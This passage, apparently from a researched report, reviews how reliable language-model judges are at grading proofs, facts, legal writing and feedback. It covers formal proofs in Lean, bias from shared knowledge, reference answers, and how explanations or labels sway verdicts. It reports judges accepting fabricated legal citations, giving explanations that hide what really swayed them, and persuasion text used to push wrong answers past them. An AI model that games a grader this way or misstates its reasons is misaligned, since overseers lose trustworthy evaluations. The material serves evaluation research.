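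The team thinks this is because pupils make more varied mistakes than models do. The pupils' faulty steps were much harder for a small language model to predict. It gave the most predictable word or symbol in the next step an average probability of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the AI solutions. Untidy presentation seems to matter less. The team took 72 answers that a judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, but the judge was still that far off on 89% of them. Asking the judge to verify its work before grading raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Showing judges two graded answers to the same problem did not bring even the best two judges above 40% exact agreement.

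Fourteen problems are too few to say how large the gap is in general. The two sets also differ because only the pupils' answers went through handwriting recognition and translation into English. The team removed answers that these steps had visibly damaged, but smaller errors may remain. Even so, accuracy measured on AI-written solutions may not hold for pupils' answers.

### Valid proofs that judges reject

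Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections to excessive strictness. The judge treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors. The low scores in complex analysis probably have a similar cause. The judges marked down standard steps in contour integration that the human experts accepted without a derivation.

A strict judge does not necessarily catch more errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 three times each on 11 valid proofs and 10 with a fatal flaw. GPT-5.4 missed the flaws and flagged valid proofs for nonexistent gaps or unexplained standard notation. Having it check one sentence at a time solved neither problem. A more elaborate system that verified each step found all 10 flaws and accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs. These results are preliminary because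 the test used only 21 proofs.

The prompt strongly affects how strict a judge is. Mahdavi and colleagues gave an open model, Qwen3-30B, three prompts for grading 204 olympiad and university competition proofs. With a general prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt designed for olympiad proofs, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes the judge as a strict grader who "pretends not to know much math" and must not fill in gaps. Such instructions are useful if the judge is too lenient, but could worsen GPT-5.5's strictness.

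Studies disagree about whether judges should check each step separately. Guo and colleagues found that it helped a lot. Combined with a list of typical errors, it raised QwQ-32B's F1 for flawed solutions from 52.9% to 74.3%. In tests by Mahdavi and colleagues, checking steps separately made acceptances more reliable but lowered overall accuracy, because the judge rejected many more correct proofs.

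The rule for combining the verdicts can explain much of this. Both studies accepted a proof only if every step passed. If a judge wrongly and independently rejects 5% of valid steps, a valid ten-step proof passes only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). This does little harm in a set where most solutions are flawed, such as Guo's, but much more where many are correct. Requiring several judges to agree involves the same trade-off. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, combined three cheap judges and found that accepted proofs were most often correct (85.5%) when all three had to agree, but that a majority vote accepted the largest share of the correct proofs (91.2%).

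### Proofs that a program can check

Some mathematicians and computer scientists avoid these problems by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, definitions, statements and proofs are all written as code, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The program doesn't fill in missing steps, and fluent wording doesn't affect its result.

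Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks for grading proofs measure the wrong thing. If models write their proofs in Lean, no judge has to read the proof. A person or a judge only has to decide whether the statement, definitions and assumptions are the intended ones.

A large example is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had announced related results hours earlier, held one of them back because its Lean check had not finished. Readers who trust Lean don't need to follow OpenAI's proof line by line, but they still need to know that the formal statement describes the same equations and the same kind of solution as the original problem.

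Small differences in a statement can change everything. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum:

- The correct version requires the set to be non-empty. It then states that some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y in the set.
- The second version leaves out the word "non-empty". It is false, because the empty set is compact but has no points at all.
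- The third version swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

Nobody can prove the second version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. The third is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a one-line proof of it that has nothing to do with maxima. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) lists cases where the writer forgot that Lean's natural numbers include 0 and that subtraction among them never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 is 0.

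For famous problems, people can agree on the formal statement in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), for example, describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Routine problems rarely get this much attention, so developers use language models to check the statements, which brings back some of the judges' weaknesses. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation into Lean only if the code compiled and two judges from different model families found it faithful. The results matched the human majority in 91.5% of cases. The test rarely accepted an unfaithful translation but rejected some faithful ones. Judging a statement is easier than judging a proof because a statement is much shorter.

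### Work that is costly to formalise

Lean is most useful when a model can write the formal proof itself. Grading a proof written in ordinary language is harder, because someone first has to translate it into Lean. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that grades proofs this way on 137 proofs from user studies. The system seldom passed an incorrect or incomplete proof, but of the 56 fully correct ones it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Its acceptances are more reliable than its rejections, as with the matching programs for final answers. When Lean rejects a translated proof, the error may be in the proof or in the translation.

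The translation can also hide a mistake. If the translating model silently repairs a faulty step, Lean accepts an argument the student never made. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore also applies the idea of faithful translation to invalid reasoning.

Word problems raise a similar difficulty. In the discounted coat example, Lean would confirm that 40 + 0.20 × 40 = 48. The solution misrepresented the question, and a person or a judge would have to catch that error when checking the formal statement. Formalising also takes a lot of work in subjects for which Lean's library lacks the basic definitions. Gonzalez and colleagues note that the work involved in formalising limits the size of formal test sets.

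Other graded work needs more than a pass or fail. A teacher may want to know whether an explanation is clear, whether a pupil used the method taught in class, or how many marks a half-finished solution deserves. The exam answers in RealMath-Eval are handwritten, often incomplete and graded step by step for partial credit.

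## How judges treat false facts they cannot check

A judge can recalculate a sum, but it can't calculate which country once had a plain green flag. Without a reference answer or a search engine, it can rely only on what it learned in training. If it never learned the fact, it has to go by how plausible the answer looks, and if it learned the same mistake as the candidate, it marks the wrong answer correct.

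### Recall and plausibility

Asked in a trivia question which North African country's flag is just green, the small model Qwen3-8B answered "Chad". The reference answer is Libya, which had such a flag until 2011. A judge can reject "Chad" if it has learned what Chad's flag looks like (blue, yellow and red stripes). Otherwise it can only go by clues, such as Chad being in roughly the right part of Africa. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a related model, Qwen3-14B, graded the answer from memory. It accepted "Chad" and explained that "the flag of Chad is indeed a single solid green rectangle". Either it had learned the same mistake or it made up a justification for a plausible answer.

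A simple model shows how missing knowledge affects the error rates. Suppose a judge knows a share k of the facts and grades those answers correctly. It accepts a share a of the remaining answers, whether they are right or wrong. Then:

- TPR = k + (1 − k)a
- TNR = k + (1 − k)(1 − a)

Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, is (1 + k)/2, where k is the share of facts the judge knows. It doesn't depend on a, the share of the remaining answers the judge accepts. If the judge knows 30% of the facts and accepts 90% of the rest, its TPR is 93% and its TNR is 37%. If it accepts only 20% of the rest, its TPR is 44% and its TNR is 86%. Balanced accuracy is 65% in both cases. A stricter prompt changes which errors this judge makes, but it needs more knowledge to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Real judges do better than this if plausible answers are more often true, and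 worse if they share the candidate's mistakes.

Supplying the missing knowledge helps a lot. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 test pairs was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the necessary knowledge in its prompt and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. The reference answer helped more partly because a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to recognise.

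Judges without a reference answer tend to be lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts and found that scores clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good on their own. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

A strong model can also reject true facts. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers were calculated from a dataset. Without the answer key, Claude Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it could not verify the statistics. Only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so rejecting an unfamiliar figure was usually right.

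Strictness also has a drawback in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of judges without reference answers and made the judges stricter in steps. When both the judge and the trained model were Qwen models, wrong answers fell from 31% to 2%, but the trained model declined more questions that it could have answered.

At one level of strictness, models trained on the judges' rejections declined 25.5 of every 100 questions whose answers they knew. Models trained on random rejections declined 26.6 at the same overall refusal rate, so the judges' rejections were barely better than random ones at preserving known answers. In one dataset, the judge-trained models also picked up the judge's gaps, declining more questions with known answers in the categories where the judge had accepted the fewest correct answers.

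### Mistakes that judge and candidate share

Badshah and colleagues' results suggest that a judge is worse at grading models related to it. The table shows how often two judges of similar size gave the right verdict from memory on four sets of trivia questions.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B's answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B |
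|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| PopQA | 44% | 68% | 61% | 64% |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 68% | 65% | 64% |

Llama was 6 to 24 points more accurate than Qwen at judging Qwen's answers. A likely explanation is that judges miss mistakes they share with the model they are grading. Greater knowledge alone should also have made Llama clearly better at judging the larger Llama model's answers, but there the two judges were about equal overall. Shared mistakes would also explain why Qwen3-8B was right less than half the time when it graded its own answers to PopQA. In tests by Lu and colleagues, judges also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

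A judge from another family helps less if both families make the same mistakes. The LLM judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* often repeated a decision model's errors. In 73 of 84 cases where the decision model was wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of a panel of three judges was wrong in the same way.

Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a claim is correct. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading judges grade 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99) but agreed less on individual answers (0.72). Giving judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of the total agreement, so much of their agreement may come from shared criteria rather than shared knowledge. The team recommends basing rubrics on knowledge of the subject.

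### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Judges can be lenient even when they have everything they need to check an answer. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They had no reference answers, because many different comments can help a student.

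Human experts labelled the 5,973 feedback comments from six of the models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 362 made incorrect suggestions and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly these rates would be right 90.6% of the time, less often than a program that accepts everything (92.4%). AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a web summary by the Singapore team, applies the two figures to all 14 models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments and accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Because invalid comments were rare, only about one in five of its rejections would have been right.

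Missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors. The prompt contained the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, so a judge could check whether a line of code existed by reading the program. The prompt may have encouraged leniency, because it presented the feedback as a teaching assistant's and its worked example showed a valid comment. The judges are also fairly old, and the study covers only one task.

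The team tried three remedies, and measured each by its largest error in estimating the share of a model's comments that were valid:

- **Majority vote.** The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote of all 14 by 14.8. Much of the remaining error came from unreadable or missing verdicts. After the team repaired most of these, the error fell to 4.8 points.
- **Minority veto.** This rule rejects a comment if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. Its largest error was 2.8 points, and missing verdicts hardly affected it. The team needed human labels to find the best threshold.
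- **Correction with human labels.** This method estimates each judge's TPR and TNR from labelled comments and adjusts the scores. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points.

The veto estimates totals much better than it judges individual comments. It rejected only 30.9% of invalid comments (the majority vote rejected 19.2%) and accepted 95.5% of valid ones. At these rates it would accept about 310 invalid comments and reject about 250 valid ones, errors that largely cancel out in the total. The total is therefore accurate enough for comparing models, but a school that used the veto to filter feedback would still show students more than two-thirds of the invalid comments.

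No voting rule can catch an error that every judge misses. All 14 judges missed the same 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the study gives both figures). If the judges had erred independently, each catching 25% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 1.8% of them (0.75¹⁴).

### The effect of a reference answer

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, measured how much a reference answer changes LLM judges' verdicts. Working in three languages, they first tested what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether and where the prompt included a reference answer.

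Without a reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding one reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case. A reversal isn't necessarily an improvement, but the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people had also labelled. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge without them.

Small judges still make mistakes when they have a reference answer. In the perovskite study, Qwen3-14B with the answer key accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. Because wrong answers were four times as common as correct ones, these errors raised the reported accuracy from 20.4% to 25.2%.

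A reference answer can also do harm when it is only one of many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested this on 310 summaries and found that a judge given a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors. Under one of the two scoring methods, the increase could have been chance. The study recommends references for questions with a single acceptable answer.

### The Polish appeal-board exam

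A reference answer also did little to help GPT-4o grade legal writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three models take the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates receive the facts of a case and write a judgment. To pass, they need 50 of 100 points and must not make any fundamental errors. The official examining committee and GPT-4o each graded the three judgments.

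| Judgment written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them all easily. The committee's totals were 29 points apart, but GPT-4o's were only 5 points apart, with Claude first. The graders were much closer on style and language, where GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 of 10 points and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee noted that GPT-4.1's text looked like a genuine ruling until read carefully.

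GPT-4o had a 12-point answer key listing the correct conclusions and the articles that supported them. The key didn't cover other articles that a judgment might cite, so GPT-4o depended on its own knowledge of Polish law to tell whether those existed. The committee found that Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the judgment's provisions as "correctly referenced".

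GPT-4o also gave too little weight to an error it could identify from the key. The buyer should have asked for a missing document under Article 107(2), but Bielik wrote a judgment that relied on Article 107(3) and interpreted it as forbidding this. GPT-4o noticed the difference, called it a "minor discrepancy" and still awarded 28 points. The committee criticised the composition of the adjudicating panel in all three judgments. The key included this criticism, but GPT-4o didn't mention it in any of its comments.

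The experiment involved only one case, three texts and one judge, a model from 2024. The committee knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have lowered its scores, although its members said the texts were so poor that this made no difference. Such bias could hardly explain a gap of 51 to 77 points.

Newer judges did better on one answer in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which compared judges with human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. The answer reached an acceptable result but did not cite Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noted the omission and gave scores of 5.5 or 6. The three human examiners disagreed about how much it mattered, giving scores of 1, 7 and 8.

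### Searching or abstaining when uncertain

Most trivia questions have a definite answer that a judge can look up. Badshah and colleagues built a system that searches the web only when the judge is uncertain, and withholds a verdict if it is still uncertain afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The judge reads the question and the candidate answer and returns "True" or "False" from memory.
2. A program takes the probability p that the model gave to "True" and calculates the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.33 when p is 0.9 and 0.06 when p is 0.99. If the entropy is at or below a first threshold, the verdict stands.
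3. Otherwise, the program enters the question into a search engine and adds the top three results to the judge's prompt.
4. The judge gives a second verdict, and the program calculates the entropy again. If it is at or below a second threshold, this verdict stands. If not, the system abstains and flags the answer for human review.

For the question about the green flag, the first search result was a Wikipedia passage about Libya's former flag. The other two were a Facebook post about the flags of Ireland and the Ivory Coast and a Reddit comment about green in Islam, neither of which helped. With these results in its prompt, Qwen3-14B rejected the answer "Chad".

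The table shows how well Qwen3-14B judged Qwen3-8B's answers. The last two columns give the share of answers that received a verdict when the system allowed up to 20% of its verdicts to be wrong.

| Questions | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Verdicts given, memory only | Verdicts given, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 86% | 87% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 61% | 77% | 14% | 81% |
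| PopQA | 65% | 88% | 15% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 78% | 35% | 86% |

The stronger Llama-3.1-70B was harder to judge. Qwen3-14B gave verdicts on only 51% of its answers to NQ-Open and 53% of those to HotpotQA.

A limit of 20% is high for many uses. At a limit of 5%, no judge gave verdicts on more than 21% of the answers in the main tests, and most gave almost none. Badshah and colleagues also tried replacing the entropy with a score from a small add-on trained to predict whether a verdict was correct. At the 5% limit, this raised the share of its own PopQA answers that Qwen3-8B gave verdicts on from 0% to 71%, but the share was at most 2% for each of the other three question sets. All four judges were small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 should give more verdicts at the same limit.

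The search results explain only part of the increase in verdicts. In one test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to HotpotQA. It gave verdicts on 5% of them from memory, 74% with the full system and 57% when the second prompt contained no search results. About three-quarters of the gain in this test therefore came without the evidence, although Badshah and colleagues attribute the gains to it. Perhaps the empty space for evidence made the judge more willing to reject answers, many of which were wrong.

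### The guarantee on error

The system sets its thresholds using labelled questions. For each pair of thresholds, it counts how many verdicts it would give and how many would be wrong. It then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to allow for chance in a sample. It chooses the pair that gives the most verdicts among those whose upper limit is within the allowed error rate.

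Suppose the allowed error rate is 20% and a pair of thresholds gives 500 verdicts. If 80 of them are wrong (16%), the upper limit is about 19%, so the pair qualifies. If 90 are wrong (18%), the upper limit is about 21%, so it doesn't. If the thresholds were fixed in advance, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at or below the upper limit.

The guarantee is weaker when the system searches through many pairs, because one of them may look good by chance. Badshah and colleagues tested a stricter calculation that accounts for this. With Qwen3-8B judging its own answers, it reduced the share of answers that received a verdict from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. In their main results, which used the simpler calculation, the average error rate stayed within the allowed limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset.

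The guarantee covers all the verdicts together, not each kind of error, so the judge could still make most of its errors by accepting false answers. It also depends on labels from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared the answers with references. The system therefore limits disagreement with that model rather than actual errors.

The thresholds need recalibrating whenever the task, the judge or the answering model changes. But when the team repeated the searches about three months later, the error rate stayed within the limit even though many of the pages were different.

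### Errors that remain after a search

Searching made the judge more uncertain about 14% to 29% of the answers, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. Badshah and colleagues describe four reasons why a wrong verdict can survive the search:

- The question is ambiguous, so the search returns pages about something else.
- The pages are relevant but lack the specific fact.
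- The pages contain the fact, but the judge still gets the verdict wrong, for instance by rejecting an answer because its exact wording doesn't appear.
- The answer means nearly the same as the reference, but the label counts it as wrong.

Another problem is that the system searches only when the judge is uncertain. If a judge is confident that Chad's flag is green, its first verdict stands without a search. Badshah and colleagues describe Qwen3-14B's mistake about the flag as a confident hallucination, but they don't report the model's entropy for that answer, so it is unclear whether the full system would have corrected it.

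## How explanations and confident wording shift a verdict

Almost any answer looks more plausible with a good explanation, especially to a judge that can't check the answer. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the answer the same and changing only what comes with it, such as an explanation, a confident tone or the name of an expert. These additions often make judges accept more wrong answers, but usually more correct ones too.

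### Leniency and discernment

If an explanation leads a judge to accept more wrong answers, it may have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or it may have made the judge more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of each answer, expressed as a single number, and accepts the answer if that number is above a threshold. It also assumes that the numbers for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

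Let H be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its TPR) and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts (1 minus its TNR). Let z(p) be the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then:

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F). This is the distance between the centres of the two curves, so a higher value means that the judge tells right from wrong better.
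- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. This is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative value means that the judge is lenient, and a positive value means that it is strict.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The z values are 1.28 and −0.84, so d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. With explanations added, it accepts 96% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones, so d′ is 2.14 and c is −0.68. The lower c means the judge has become more lenient, while the nearly unchanged d′ means it can still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Its balanced accuracy nevertheless fell from 85% to 80.5%, so a reader who looked only at accuracy could wrongly conclude that this ability had declined.

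The two problems need different remedies, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out. A stricter instruction mainly changes c.

The theory fits language models fairly well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompt changes meant to bias the answers moved the criterion in all 14 usable comparisons and d′ in only three. When given a base rate, five of the six post-trained models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as probability theory would justify. Telling a judge how often answers are wrong could therefore shift its verdicts too far.

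### Ordinary explanations and deliberate persuasion

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used these measures on 14 judges that can read images. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Only the text that came with the answer changed:

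- **Plain justification.** GPT-5.4 mini explained in 80 to 100 words why the answer was right.
- **Original reasoning.** This was the reasoning that the model had written when it answered the question.
- **Persuasive argument.** The model rewrote the reasoning with one of 41 persuasion techniques.
- **Generic text.** This control sounded like an explanation but would have fitted any question.
- **Mismatched reasoning.** In this control, the reasoning belonged to another question in the same field. One example discussed the burden of disease in Tajikistan.

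The table shows averages over the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 76.7% | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 88.3% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 74.9% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
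| Mismatched reasoning | 74.5% | 46.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Ordinary explanations moved verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. Both made the judges more lenient without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones (d′), although the estimates are too rough to rule out a small change. The generic text made judges slightly stricter, so the presence of an explanation can't by itself explain the leniency. The text apparently had to support the particular answer being judged.

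Three models rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers. Arguments that cited an authority lowered that rate by about 12 points, roughly as much as a plain justification. Other researchers found that text written specifically to manipulate judges can raise the scores of wrong answers.

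After calling a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", judges accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a supporting explanation, compared with 10% when it came with the generic text. Average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges also accepted more correct answers.

The effect on a benchmark score would be much larger. GPT-5.4 mini's true score was 47%. At the average rates in the table, the judges would give it 67% if its answers came without explanations and 78% if they came with plain justifications.

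### Which judges moved, and how far

The share of wrong answers rejected fell most among the eight open models, by about 20 points. Qwen3-VL-2B fell from 66.7% to 27.1% with plain justifications. Four of the six commercial models fell by 4 to 13 points, while the other two rejected more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, but its results were much the same with generic text, so the explanations themselves probably had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to 38.5% and also accepted more correct answers, so it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

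The judges behind these figures could barely tell right from wrong answers to begin with, and the commercial ones ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. On these, persuasive arguments reduced the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to about 77%. The drop is smaller, but it shows that judges can be swayed even on questions they can answer themselves.

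Having the judge reason first helped only a little. When six open judges were asked to think step by step before their verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 without this step. But the reasoning also raised their ratings when there was no explanation.

The format mattered more. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the explanation and the answer formed a single response, as in an ordinary chat reply, so the main results may understate the effect on judges that grade whole replies.

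### Explanations that make judges stricter

Explanations can also have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five judges checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and the prompt always included the review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had chosen the restaurant. The most elaborate account included a claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion that a bad recommendation broke.

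This false claim rarely misled the judges, which rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account. But they also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones without an account and 60% with the most elaborate one. The criterion c, where a higher value means a stronger tendency to reject, rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while the sensitivity d′ changed little (2.42 to 2.68). Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by only about 10 percentage points.

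About 60% of the wrong rejections included the complaint that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. This complaint disappeared after Chen and colleagues labelled each review with the restaurant's name. Wrong rejections became less common, but three of the judges still grew stricter as the accounts grew longer. In some of their remaining rejections, these judges treated a criterion that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

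The result probably differs from that of the image experiment because the judges could check the claims more easily. The reviews were text, and the prompt included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify its claims. A longer account therefore gave the judge more claims to check and more chances to find an unsupported one. In the image experiment, the evidence was a picture that many of the judges read poorly, so they could rely on a confident description of it instead.

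The judge's ability matters too. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions, with and without seeing the model's reasoning. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The rates, d′ and c in this table are calculated from the study's error shares.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
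|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer only | 90% | 77% | 0.53 | −1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 97% | 92% | 0.40 | −1.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answer only | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer only | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
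| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | 0.64 |

The weaker judges became more lenient and the stronger ones stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes make good use of the reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 76.2% and Claude's from 75.8% to 84.0%. But the table suggests that these two judges only became stricter, because neither one's d′, which measures how well a judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, rose. Both rejected more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, which raises accuracy when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. The same shift would have lowered accuracy if most of the answers had been correct. The d′ values are rough because the set had only 116 correct answers.

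Convincing reasoning can mislead strong judges too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that judges have more trouble detecting the errors of strong models.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A judge's explanation rarely mentions what swayed the verdict, which makes it a poor safeguard. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, labelling an answer as written in 2025 instead of 1950 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the date. The six judges, all fairly old models, also favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's or a language model's, and almost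 never gave this as a reason.

Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations on the factual questions, but the date still shifted its choices by 37 points.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) ran a causal test of the same problem. In most of the experiments, one model paraphrased the same content twice, so neither summary was really better. The researchers told five small open judges that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software, then swapped the labels, replaced them with meaningless badges or removed them. Since the texts stayed the same, only the labels could explain a systematic change in the verdicts.

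The judges first gave a verdict with false labels. After learning the true labels, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Even when they kept the verdict, the explanation often changed. In such cases, the wording of about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations matched the label, compared with at most 10% for three of the other judges.

This is good evidence that the labels influenced verdicts, but weaker evidence about the reasons. Any change to a prompt can change the wording of a reply, so a rewritten explanation is not necessarily false. The study's main measure of rewriting is also hard to interpret. Its average distances of 0.75 to 0.81 are implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict, since 0.5 already means the texts are unrelated. The finding that explanations took on the language of the label is more convincing, but it held clearly for only two of the five judges.

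The most effective remedy was to collect the evidence before any verdict. The judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each note with quotations. It then scored the summaries from these notes alone, without changing the notes, and ranked the summaries only after scoring them. The share of verdicts that changed after the true labels appeared fell to between 5% and 22%.

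Telling the judge to consider the same four criteria did not work as well, and it made the judge more easily swayed by an assertive tone. When the team rewrote one summary more assertively, 4% to 11% of the verdicts moved towards that summary with an ordinary prompt, 8% to 14% with the four criteria, and at most 2% with the evidence first. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that an assertive tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency.

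Part of the improvement came from more ties. A tie was the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but more ties could hide small real differences elsewhere. The study covers only summaries and small models, and reports no confidence intervals.

### Judges that review their own verdicts

If a judge has information that confident wording can mislead, it might be able to correct itself. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven kinds of bias in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. For two of them, the team paired true answers with false ones. They added fabricated citations and scholarly language to the false answers in one set, and made the false answers sound certain and the true ones hesitant in the other.

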